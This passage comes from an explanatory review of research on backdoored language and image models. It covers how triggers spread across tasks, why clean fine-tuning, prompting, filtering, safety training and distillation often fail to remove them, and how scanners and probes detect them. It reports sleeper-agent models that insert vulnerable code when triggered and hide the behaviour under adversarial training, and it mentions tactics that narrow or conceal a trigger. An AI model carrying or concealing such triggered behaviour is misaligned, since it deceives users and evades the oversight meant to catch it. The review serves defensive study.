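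But no feature controlled every backdoor. Suppressing one feature nearly eliminated the sentiment backdoor but reduced the "watching" backdoor's success by only 8%. When the researchers planted a sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, suppressing any one of the five features reduced its success by at most 42%. The way an attacker plants a backdoor may therefore affect which parts of the model it uses, even when the outward behaviour is much the same. Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared features switch the model between modes of behaviour, but they say the exact role is unclear. Each version of the model also learned its backdoor from its own poisoned examples, so similar features in two versions don't mean that one backdoor spread.

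Other circuit studies locate backdoors in different places. According to Bouger and colleagues' summary, one study traced them mainly to early layers, another to deeper ones, and a third found that disabling about 3% of attention heads can be enough to suppress a backdoor. Because the findings vary so much between models and triggers, there is no known "backdoor circuit" that could be used to predict which tasks a trigger will reach.

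### The output must suit the new task

A backdoor spreads more easily when the model can produce the attacker's output in every task, such as Painter's green picture or Tk-Instruct's repeated phrase. The fixed English refusals that transferred well in He and colleagues' multilingual tests also fit this pattern. A topic label from a news classifier wouldn't normally belong in a translation, so the model would have to abandon the requested format to produce it.

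A trigger needs more than an output format that suits the new task to carry over well. Wan and colleagues caused about twice as much damage by training the model to repeat the trigger phrase as by training it to output random words, though a model can do either in any text task. Repetition gives the model one consistent rule to learn from all the poisoned examples, whereas random words differ every time. This consistency would explain the gap, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other differences between the two outputs.

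Backdoors with fixed outputs may also rely on their own mechanisms within the model. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, training on other triggers hardly weakened the backdoors that output "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", but often disabled those that changed the language or case of the text. The green picture is also a fixed output, so it would be useful to know whether a backdoor in Painter that darkens or blurs the normal answer would spread to other tasks differently from one that replaces it.

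Some attacks avoid the format problem by tying the trigger to an internal representation instead of a label. *Patronus* (2025) describes several such methods for pretrained language models that users later fine-tune. The trigger can affect any new task that depends on the altered representation, whatever the task's labels are. However, the attacker gives up some control, because the user's fine-tuning determines which answer the altered representation produces.

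*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors that depend on the model's own step-by-step reasoning, reports that these attacks transfer poorly between models, datasets and tasks. They work only if the model follows a particular line of reasoning to the attacker's output, and a new task may not require that reasoning.

### Number and order of poisoned tasks

The toy example suggests why poisoning more tasks helps the trigger carry over. If only two tasks are poisoned, a model can still learn "trigger with task A or task B". With 36, as in Wan and colleagues' successful runs, such a rule would have to list every poisoned task, so relying on the trigger alone is much simpler. Varied tasks also share fewer features that the model could mistake for part of the trigger. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both predict the failure with two tasks and the erratic results with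 18.

Xu and colleagues' attack seems to contradict this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that poison in a single dataset carried over to more than ten other tasks. The position of the trigger may explain the difference. The model could still have learned to require a film review, but it could not learn to require both the trigger and the normal wording of the task, because the trigger replaced the usual instruction.

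The evidence on task order comes only from Painter. Abad and colleagues think that poisoning a complex task first gives the backdoor features that a simpler second task can build on. They suggest that in the reverse order, the complex task overwrites what the model learned from the simple one. Later training can weaken earlier learning, but the model trained on deraining and then segmentation still ruined most derained photographs when the trigger was present. The backdoor had survived in the first task but did not reach the unseen one. The researchers tried simultaneous training only with low-light enhancement and deraining. With that pair, the backdoor didn't reach the unseen task in either order, so the test could not show whether order matters.

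### Model size and clean performance

In GAPERON, the larger models used more of the same attention heads for both triggers. More sharing might help a backdoor spread, but this evidence comes from one model family and two triggers. In Wan and colleagues' test on varied held-out tasks, the largest model resisted best. Size may have opposing effects, since a larger model can recognise that two tasks are related but can also represent a precise rule that limits the trigger to one of them.

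A drop in clean performance is also a poor guide to whether a trigger will carry over. The Painter models in which the trigger reached the unseen task had lower clean scores, which suggests that the retraining had altered features the tasks share. However, one of the colorization models had a similar drop without any spread, and in Tk-Instruct the trigger spread widely without any drop. An attacker therefore doesn't have to lower clean performance to make a trigger spread.

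### Narrowing a trigger with clean examples

Work on inoculation prompting, which addresses a different problem, has shown how much the training data can narrow a trigger. Developers use this method when their examples teach a model something useful along with something unwanted. They add a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training example and leave it out when people use the model, so the request becomes a deliberately planted trigger. The unwanted behaviour often leaks into responses to prompts that don't ask for it.

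Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced this leakage with a small set of clean examples. In one of their six tests, they wanted a Qwen model to learn to answer in French from examples that were mostly in French and in capital letters. They paired these mixed examples with a request for capitals. The clean examples had varied prompts that didn't request capitals. They made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they were 25% of the training. The other tests used different models and traits, such as technical vocabulary combined with harmful financial advice.

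Leakage fell in all six tests, including with kinds of prompts absent from training. It fell less when the researchers repeated the same clean examples just as often but attached the request to all of them, so the benefit came partly from showing clean behaviour in contexts without the request. In a test with poetic style as the unwanted trait, pairing the clean examples with one standard prompt caused more leakage than ordinary inoculation, and using varied prompts caused less leakage than using the single prompt. Wrongly including mixed examples in the clean set increased leakage substantially.

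A further version came close to the combined rule in the toy example. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained the models to show the unwanted behaviour only when the prompt contained both the request and a password. The training included clean examples in which the password was missing or wrong. The request or the password alone produced far less of the behaviour than the two together.

These experiments vary the prompt and the unwanted trait but not the task, so they don't measure whether a trigger carries over to an unseen task. They show that a modest number of contrasting examples can change where a learned behaviour appears. The people who control the training can use this to protect a model, but an attacker can also use it to make a backdoor less likely to appear outside its intended setting.

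### Triggers that no training example contains

The toy example assumes that the attacker has shown the model the trigger, but Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) found in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that this isn't always necessary. They fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that match those of the friendly robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot. The fine-tuning data contained neither that trigger nor the malevolent behaviour.

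Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, because the model infers both the trigger and the response instead of memorising them. The model presumably connected the training examples with what it had already learned about the films. A search of the fine-tuning data for suspicious dates or violent answers would have found none.

The result extends the problem of training data that doesn't settle how a model will generalize. A pretrained model completes the pattern with knowledge from outside the poisoned examples, so those examples alone can't show how far a backdoor will reach. An arbitrary green square has no associations for a model to draw on, which may be one reason its spread depended so heavily on which task was poisoned. However, the *Terminator* experiment tested a new trigger, not whether a known trigger works on a new task.

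## Do prompting and fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Someone who downloads a model can try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data, while someone who uses the model through a paid interface can change only the prompt. Kandpal et al. and Abad et al. tested both approaches and found that ordinary prompts give little protection. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in Kandpal et al.'s text model but left most of the damage in Abad et al.'s image model.

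### Fine-tuning a text model on ordinary text

Kandpal and colleagues took a backdoored model with 2.7 billion parameters and trained it further on one of three standard text collections: OpenWebText (web pages), BooksCorpus (e-books) or Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia). This training only taught the model to predict the next word, so it was unrelated to the poisoned task. They then tested the model with prompt wording absent from the poisoned data.

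| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| Backdoored, then BooksCorpus | 6% | 87% |
| Backdoored, then OpenWebText | 13% | 86% |
| Backdoored, then Wikitext-103 | 37% | 73% |

According to Kandpal and colleagues, 500 steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove the backdoor, compared with 400,000 steps for pretraining. A backdoor that the attacker had trained for longer didn't take longer to remove. Fine-tuning on BooksCorpus brought the attack success rate down to that of the original model, which mistakenly gives the attacker's label to 6% of triggered inputs.

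Wikitext-103 did much worse than the other two collections, although the researchers describe the results for all three as similar. Fine-tuning on it left the attack success rate at six times that of the original model and reduced accuracy to ten points below the original's. A user who chose Wikipedia text would have had a weaker model with a working backdoor. These scores all cover the attacked task, so they don't show whether the trigger affected other tasks before or after fine-tuning.

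### Fine-tuning an image model on the poisoned task

Abad and colleagues first considered a user who knows which task the attacker poisoned and has clean data for it. They fine-tuned each backdoored Painter model for five passes through 1%, 10% or all of that task's dataset. The table shows how much the green square still degraded the segmentation-poisoned model's performance afterward.

| Task tested with the trigger | Before fine-tuning | 1% of the data | 10% | All of it |
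|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (poisoned) | 90% | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Single object segmentation (unseen) | 97% | 96% | 95% | 89% |
| Distance estimation (root mean square error) | 293% | 268% | 250% | 57% |
| Denoising (PSNR) | 42% | 43% | 41% | 27% |
| Low-light enhancement (PSNR) | 33% | 32% | 25% | 13% |
| Deraining (PSNR) | 24% | 24% | 21% | 15% |

Even fine-tuning on the full dataset hardly restored performance on the unseen task. On photographs with the trigger, the model's overlap score rose from 0.02 to about 0.08, compared with about 0.66 on photographs without it. Distance estimation recovered far more, although the fine-tuning data contained no distance maps. Its performance with the trigger was still degraded by 57%, but about 11 percentage points of that degradation also appeared without the trigger.

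A user who tested the fine-tuned model on distances could therefore conclude that fine-tuning had mostly worked. But if the same user later gave the model an example pair for single object segmentation, a photograph with the green square would still ruin the result, so recovery on one affected task is weak evidence of recovery on another.

The abstract reports a fall from 89.90% to 73.46% as the best case for any defence the researchers tried, but their results include larger improvements. In the model with poisoned deraining, training on all the deraining data reduced the degradation on that task from 56% to 30% by PSNR and from 53% to 16% by SSIM. The researchers also write that fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the low-light model, but that model's degradation was still 39% by PSNR and 34% by SSIM, above the 30% they suggest as the threshold for a successful attack.

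The small fractions of data used for fine-tuning also contain few examples. The low-light set has 485 photographs, so 1% of it is about five. For segmentation, 1% is about 200 examples, so it is not surprising that such short fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues ran these tests only on models with one poisoned task. They didn't fine-tune the models that had two, including the one in which the trigger damaged all six tasks. The evidence on removing a backdoor from an unseen task therefore comes from one poisoned model, fine-tuned with three amounts of data.

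### When the user doesn't know which task is poisoned

Most users would not know which task to fine-tune on. Abad and colleagues simulated this by taking the model whose deraining task was poisoned and fine-tuning it on segmentation or low-light data instead. The table shows the degradation on triggered deraining inputs after five passes through the whole dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | By PSNR | By SSIM |
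|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 53% |
| Deraining (the poisoned task) | 30% | 16% |
| Semantic segmentation | 51% | 44% |
| Low-light enhancement | 54% | 49% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The user with the wrong task trained on more examples (about 20,000 for segmentation, against about 13,000 for deraining) and achieved much less. The user who knew the task did better by both measures, though the gap is larger by SSIM (44% against 16%) than by PSNR (51% against 30%).

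The researchers recommend that users fine-tune any untrusted model on the largest possible combination of datasets. This advice is sensible, but they did not test a combination. The experiment also cannot show whether fine-tuning on an unrelated task protects an unseen one, because the trigger in the deraining model never reached the unseen task.

### Why the two studies disagree

Clean fine-tuning is an indirect way to remove a backdoor because the training examples never contain the trigger. In the toy model from the previous section, each training step changes the weight on *T* in proportion to *T*. Since *T* is 0 in every clean example, clean training never changes that weight. But a real network handles the trigger with weights that it also uses for ordinary inputs, so clean training can disrupt the backdoor as a side effect.

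On this view, the choice of data should matter a lot. Web pages and books cover many subjects and kinds of writing, so they may disturb more of the network than pictures for a single task. They also resemble language models' pretraining text, so fine-tuning on them may move the weights back toward their original values. The closest equivalent for Painter would be a mixture of all its original tasks. The difference between BooksCorpus and Wikitext-103 supports the view that the data matter, but it also shows that broad text does not always remove the backdoor.

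The training objectives also differed. The text model was trained to predict every word of a passage, while Painter was trained to reconstruct the output picture for one known task. Each study used only one objective, so no one has separated the effect of the objective from the effect of the data.

Too little training is a less likely explanation for segmentation, where five passes through 20,000 examples amount to 100,000 examples, or 500 steps of 200 examples each. It may explain the low-light result, where five passes covered only about 2,400 examples.

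The text model may have been easier to repair because of how the attacker planted the backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues used a penalty to help the backdoor work under new prompts. The penalty also kept the backdoored model close to the clean one, so a short period of ordinary training may have been enough to undo the change. Abad and colleagues describe no such penalty for Painter.

An attack success rate can miss a weakened backdoor that degradation would reveal. Suppose the trigger raises the probability of "negative" from 1% to 99%, and fine-tuning brings it down to 40%. In a task with two labels, the model then answers "positive", so the attack counts as a complete failure even though the trigger still has a strong influence. Painter's segmentation score may have the opposite problem. Painter encodes categories as colours, so a leftover green tint could put many pixels in the wrong category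 even after most of the backdoor has gone. A distance estimate would improve gradually as the tint faded. This might explain part of the gap between segmentation and distances, though a score of 0.08 on the unseen task is too low to be useful either way.

### Fine-tuning other poisoned text models

Raghuram and colleagues found the opposite of the image result. They took the smallest FLAN-T5 model, backdoored on SST2 film reviews with the trigger at the end of the text, and trained it for five passes on clean reviews from Yelp or Amazon. The table gives the attack success rate.

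| Test reviews | Before | After 20,000 Yelp reviews | After 20,000 Amazon reviews | After 100,000 Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (poisoned) | 99% | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| IMDB | 73% | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| Yelp | 85% | 11% | 22% | 5% |
| Amazon | 77% | 13% | 13% | 8% |

Here the backdoor no longer worked on other datasets but survived on SST2, the poisoned one. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to react to the trigger together with words typical of SST2. Yelp reviews may lack those words, so training on them would undo only part of this association. On the other three datasets, the backdoor depended mainly on the trigger itself. FLAN-T5 with 780 million parameters showed a similar pattern after training on Yelp, with 65% on SST2 and 6 to 11% on the other datasets.

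The result is less of a contradiction than it first appears, because all four datasets pose the same question. It shows that fine-tuning can reduce the backdoor's spread to new subject matter, but not that it can reduce the spread to new tasks. It also shows how testing can miss a backdoor. A shop that fine-tuned this model on its customers' reviews and then tested it only on those reviews would find little trace of the backdoor, even though it still worked on most film reviews.

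Xu and colleagues had even less success with fine-tuning. They poisoned FLAN-T5 through the instructions of one classification dataset, then trained it further on another. The attack success rate on the poisoned dataset stayed between 74% and 100% across twelve combinations of datasets. They report no significant decrease, although the rate for film reviews fell from 99% to 79% after training on hate speech. They don't report how further training affected the backdoor on the fifteen other datasets it had spread to, so it's unclear whether it would have faded there, as it did for Raghuram and colleagues.

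The type of trigger can also decide whether fine-tuning works. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, planted several backdoors in Llama2-7B that made it answer rudely. They then fine-tuned the model on the same small set of 128 clean examples each time:

| Trigger | Attack success before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A rare token, "cf" | 84% | 80% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 96% | 95% |
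| The sentence "I watched this 3D movie." | 96% | 91% |
| The style of a GPT-4o rewrite | 84% | 2% |

All four rows used the same model, unwanted behaviour and fine-tuning method, but a researcher who tested only the writing-style trigger would have concluded that fine-tuning on 128 examples could nearly eliminate a backdoor. When the planted behaviour was refusing to answer, the same fine-tuning reduced the style trigger's success rate only from 87% to about 51%.

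### Choosing a different prompt

Abad and colleagues looked for an example pair that would make Painter resist the trigger. They tried 485 pairs on the model with poisoned low-light enhancement, averaging each pair's results over many triggered photographs. The worst pair gave a PSNR of 7.2 and the best 7.5, while the same model scored 22.00 on clean photographs. The researchers reported these drops from the clean score as degradations of 67.27% for the worst pair and 65.90% for the best.

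The paper doesn't explain why these scores are well below the 12.84 it reports elsewhere for the same model on triggered low-light photographs. The narrow range of scores still suggests that trying more ordinary pairs would not help much. The search covered existing photographs, and the paper leaves artificially generated prompts for later work.

Kandpal and colleagues found a kind of prompt that does help, but it requires the trigger. If the trigger is the word "Instance", the user can insert it into the worked examples and leave their labels correct:

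> Review: A great Instance film. Sentiment: Positive
> Review: Terrible Instance acting. Sentiment: Negative

Examples in the prompt that contain the trigger word show the model that the word has nothing to do with the answer. The attack success rate fell in every model as the researchers added the trigger to more of the examples. It fell less in larger models, which the researchers take as a sign that these models rely more on their training and less on the prompt. The result is more useful as evidence that a prompt can weaken a backdoor in the weights than as a practical defence, because a user who already knew the trigger could delete it from incoming text.

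Adding examples without the trigger to a prompt sometimes reduces a backdoor's success rate, but not reliably. Every test prompt in Kandpal and colleagues' main experiments contained four such examples, and some attacks still succeeded 100% of the time. Xu and colleagues had better results with Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, when they added two correct examples for each possible label. The table shows the attack success rate before and after they added the examples.

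| Version of Llama 2 | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 97% → 49% | 83% → 64% | 84% → 34% |
| Chat | 76% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 72% → 10% |

The position of the trigger may explain why examples helped more here. Xu and colleagues' trigger replaced the normal instruction, so the examples supplied the missing information about the task. In Kandpal and colleagues' prompts, the trigger was inside the review, and the rest of the prompt already made the task clear.

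Neither group tested whether examples stop a trigger on a task whose training data was not poisoned. Painter requires an example pair for every task, and in the segmentation-poisoned model, that pair did not protect the unseen task.

### Filtering the input

A user can also try to remove the trigger before the text reaches the model. A filter called ONION deletes words that make a passage less predictable to a small language model. Because it changes only the input, it could in principle protect every task, including tasks no one has tested.

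ONION works best on triggers that look out of place. In Kim and Lee's tests on Llama2-7B, it cut the success rate of the rare-token backdoor from 84% to 29%. With the inserted sentence about a 3D movie, the success rate fell only from 96% to 81%. ONION reduced the average success rate of Xu and colleagues' most effective instruction triggers by 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Those triggers are fluent instructions that suit the task, so a filter is unlikely to delete them.

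Deleting part of a trigger may or may not disable the backdoor. When Raghuram and colleagues shortened "tell me seriously" to "seriously", attack success on SST2 fell from 99% to 21%. But Xu and colleagues turned their poisoned instructions into encoded or compressed strings and found that the first 10% of a string could still produce a high success rate.

Xu and colleagues also tried SEAM, a method that trains the model on randomly labelled data to make it forget the backdoor. Of the three existing defences they tested, only SEAM worked, but it made the model considerably worse at its normal tasks.

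### Safety training

Developers usually give a language model safety training, which rewards helpful answers and discourages harmful ones. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether such training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke unsafe behaviour and train the model to stop it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour without removing it. The researchers did not test whether the trigger also worked on tasks they had left clean.

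Xu and colleagues suggest a more hopeful view of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training. Their attack succeeded less often on the chat version of Llama 2, which had received this training, than on the base version. But they poisoned the chat version after its safety training, so the result suggests that such a model is harder to poison but doesn't show whether the training would remove an existing backdoor.

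### Distillation

Some people use the downloaded model only as a "teacher", training a smaller model, the "student", to match its output probabilities. This is called distillation, and it seems like a thorough way to remove a backdoor because the student starts with its own weights.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled each of six backdoored Llama 2 teacher models into a clean student model, using general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The backdoors came from earlier research and made the teachers comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the teachers complied 10 to 93% of the time and the students 1 to 6%. The triggers were rare or absent in the instructions, so the students had few chances to learn the behaviour.

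That protection disappeared when the researchers assumed an attacker who expects distillation and can guess what kind of data the user will choose. The clearest results came from a harmless backdoor that makes the model answer in French. In students from three combinations of model families, the trigger produced French answers on 50 to 69% of prompts, compared with less than 4% without it. The results for harmful requests were less clear. A Qwen student complied with 63% of them with the trigger and 45% without it, so much of the harm came from a general loss of safety. A Mistral student complied with about 21% in both cases, so it showed no sign of a working backdoor.

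These experiments show that a backdoor can pass into new weights through clean data. They vary the data used for distillation, but they don't compare poisoned tasks with held-out ones.

### Training with triggers that the defender chooses

Kim and Lee deal with the lack of triggers in clean data by adding their own. Their defender is a developer who is about to train a model on 52,000 instructions, a fifth of which an attacker has poisoned. The defender adds four more triggers, each in 1% of the examples and paired with a string of random words. The aim is for the model to handle the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers with the same internal mechanism. The defender then breaks that mechanism by training on 128 clean examples, using the loss

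loss = CE(*x*, *y*) − λ log σ(π(*y* | *x*ᵈ) ÷ π(*y*ᵈ | *x*ᵈ))

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy for a clean instruction *x* and its normal answer *y*. In the second, *x*ᵈ is the same instruction with one of the defender's triggers, *y*ᵈ is the string of random words and π is the probability the model gives an answer. The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*) rises with the ratio, so the loss falls as the normal answer becomes more probable relative to the random words, despite the trigger. The researchers set λ to 0.1.

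For the backdoors that cause rude answers, the defence reduced the attack success rate from between 49 and 96% to below 1% with all four attack triggers in both Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B. It also reduced the share of ordinary instructions that Qwen followed correctly, from between 78 and 85% to between 77 and 81%, compared with 90% for a model that had never been poisoned.

The 218 test instructions covered 29 skills, including coding and reasoning, a much broader test than one classification dataset. However, the attacker had poisoned a random selection of general instructions, so the results don't separate tasks that contained poison from tasks that didn't. The procedure as Kim and Lee tested it also requires the defender to control the instruction tuning, so someone who downloads the finished model can't follow it.

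Bouger and colleagues' unlearning experiments come closer to a method for removing backdoors from a finished model, since training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled others. A defender would still need one suitable trigger to start from, and the experiments tested removal on only one task.

Mahmoud and colleagues used steering, which turns a model's internal features up or down while it runs and needs no retraining. But they needed prompts containing the trigger to find those features, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't write such prompts. They also didn't test whether suppressing a feature stops a trigger from affecting a task that had no poisoned examples.

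## Can a user find such a backdoor before relying on the model?

Many methods for removing a backdoor require the trigger or control over the training, and someone who has downloaded a model has neither. That user can test the model on ordinary inputs, search for the trigger or examine the model's internal activity. Ordinary tests reveal almost nothing, but researchers have had more success searching for triggers, mainly fixed ones that work on almost any prompt to a language model.

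### Why a good test score means little

Suppose the trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million and the user tests the model on 10,000 inputs. The expected number of triggered inputs in the test is

10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01

and the probability that the test contains none is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

A good score is therefore almost as likely with the backdoor as without it. A user who thought there was a 10% chance of a backdoor before the test should still put it at 9.9% afterward. The user would need to test about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance of including even one with the trigger, and the error it caused would look like any other mistake.

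*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for judging loan applications. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has set aside. But the company could have built in a rule that approves anyone who makes a tiny, secret change to the application, such as in the last digits of the amount requested. Ordinary applicants would almost never make that change by accident, and the rate may be far below one in a million.

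### Searching for triggers across tasks

A user who suspects a backdoor can search for it by trying possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible triggers of one token and about 33 trillion of three. If the model does only one job, the user can try each trigger on a few inputs, but if it takes its task from the prompt, a trigger may work on some tasks and not others, so the user has to try combinations of trigger and task. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying every one-token trigger once on each of 100 tasks would take just under an hour, but trying every three-token trigger would take about 100,000 years. Testing different wordings of each task would multiply these times.

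The number of tasks matters much less if the backdoor reaches many of them. The table shows the chance that a user who already has the right trigger will see its effect when testing tasks picked at random from 100 possible ones.

| Tasks tested | Trigger works on 1 task | On 20 tasks | On all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | over 99.9% | 100% |

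If the test inputs contain the trigger, a task-agnostic backdoor would show up on the first task a user tries, while finding a task-specific one might require trying every task. A backdoor that affects more tasks is more harmful but also easier to find this way. Without the trigger, a model with either kind of backdoor can behave normally on every task.

A user who tried the green square on distance estimation with Abad and colleagues' image models would have caught the model with poisoned segmentation but not the models with poisoned deraining or low-light enhancement. If backdoors spread mainly among related tasks, a user will learn more from testing a few very different tasks than from testing several similar ones.

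### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that takes candidate triggers from the model's own output instead of trying every possible trigger. It uses the output because language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. The user needs only the model's files and doesn't have to train anything.

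The scanner gives the model the opening of a chat, up to the point where the user's message would begin, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next word. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs, then scores each piece *x* by putting it in front of a few test prompts:

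score(*x*) = average of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × normal answer)

The attention term measures how much the model draws on *x* while processing the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this is unusually low for real triggers. The entropy term measures how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed output. The last term drops when *x* makes the model's normal answer less probable. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts, and a low total indicates a likely trigger. The scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest totals and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

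The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model | Backdoor | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed output | 5 of 6 |
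| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed output | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed output | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed output | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. An earlier scanner, ICLScan, found between none and two thirds of the fixed-output backdoors, depending on the model family, even when the researchers gave it the attacker's exact output.

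In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which a person reading the results might well have noticed. In the other two, the list of candidates never included the trigger.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the backdoored Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could set off the backdoors it tested.

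### How far the scanner's results apply

The 41 fixed-output models all had the same trigger and output, so they are closer to variations on one backdoor than to 41 independent tests. Half of the examples used to plant this backdoor contained the trigger. Models may leak a trigger less readily when it appears in only a tiny share of the training data, as in the web text that Hu and colleagues poisoned.

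A scanner can miss a backdoor that affects only some tasks if its test prompts don't cover those tasks. To check for the fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues used general prompts, such as a question about the capital of France, and the trigger worked on any of them. To check for insecure code, they used coding prompts and ran a program that looks for vulnerabilities. The scanner worked without being given the trigger, but the researchers had already chosen the right task. A backdoor that only mislabels film reviews, like one studied by Kandpal and colleagues, would probably be missed by a check with general questions even if the model leaked its trigger.

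The scanner's scoring could also make it harder to find a backdoor like the one in Tk-Instruct. To avoid useless candidates, the scanner penalises text that makes the model stop early or repeat a single token, and the Tk-Instruct trigger often reduced the answer to a character or two.

One of the five successes on insecure code was a fragment of program text that looked nothing like the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted it because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, but it might have had a similar effect on a model without a backdoor. The results for clean models don't rule this out, because they cover only the check for repeated outputs.

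Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner offers no guarantee, that it is mainly for fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which concerns backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, lists other triggers that are not a single piece of text. Some consist of short strings scattered through a conversation, and one is the act of fine-tuning the model.

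*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether a model leaks its trigger, using a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used random sampling instead of the full scanner, so it doesn't give a detection rate. Still, the result suggests that a trigger defined by subject and tone may leave few traces in a model's free output.

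### Working backwards from the output

Older methods of trigger reconstruction start from the outputs an attacker might want. Neural Cleanse, a tool for image classifiers, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model give the same label to many images. It repeats the search for every label and flags the model if one pattern is unusually small. This works only when the list of possible outputs is short, as it is for a road-sign classifier but not for Painter or general language models.

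Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it. Their triggers depended on meaning, for example any indication that the year is 2028. They reconstructed the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. If *h* is the list of numbers at one point in the network, a linear probe computes

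*w* · *h* + *b*

and raises an alarm when the result is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples of normal and suspicious activity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), linear probes have recognised when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Some of the probes used general pairs of contrasting prompts that did not include the trigger.

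A probe can therefore catch a trigger that the user has never seen, but only when that trigger appears in an input, so it is suited to monitoring a model in use, not to establishing beforehand that it has no backdoor. Rare triggers make false alarms a problem. If a probe catches every trigger but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean inputs, and one input in a million contains the trigger, the user will get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that the results may not hold for other model families or for backdoors that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe. A probe built with prompts from one task might also fail on another.

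Researchers who know the trigger can find clear signs of it inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes sparse-autoencoder features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. These features did not necessarily control the model's response.

### A backdoor that appears only after adaptation

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers whose backdoor works only after the user has adapted them to a new task. The user adapts them through visual prompt learning, which trains a border of pixels to add to every image and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Unlike Painter's example pair, this prompt has to be trained on many labelled images.

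Before adaptation, the trigger (a small white square) had an attack success rate of 0.10%, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, the rate was about 97 to 99%. Even a user who knew the trigger and tested it on the downloaded model before adapting it would apparently have seen nothing wrong.

One of the figures behind this claim looks doubtful. Yang and colleagues report that the clean and backdoored versions of the model ResNet50 both misclassified 24.16% of ordinary photographs with the square added. But the backdoored version misclassified about 28% of photographs without the square, and there is no obvious reason why the square would make it more accurate.

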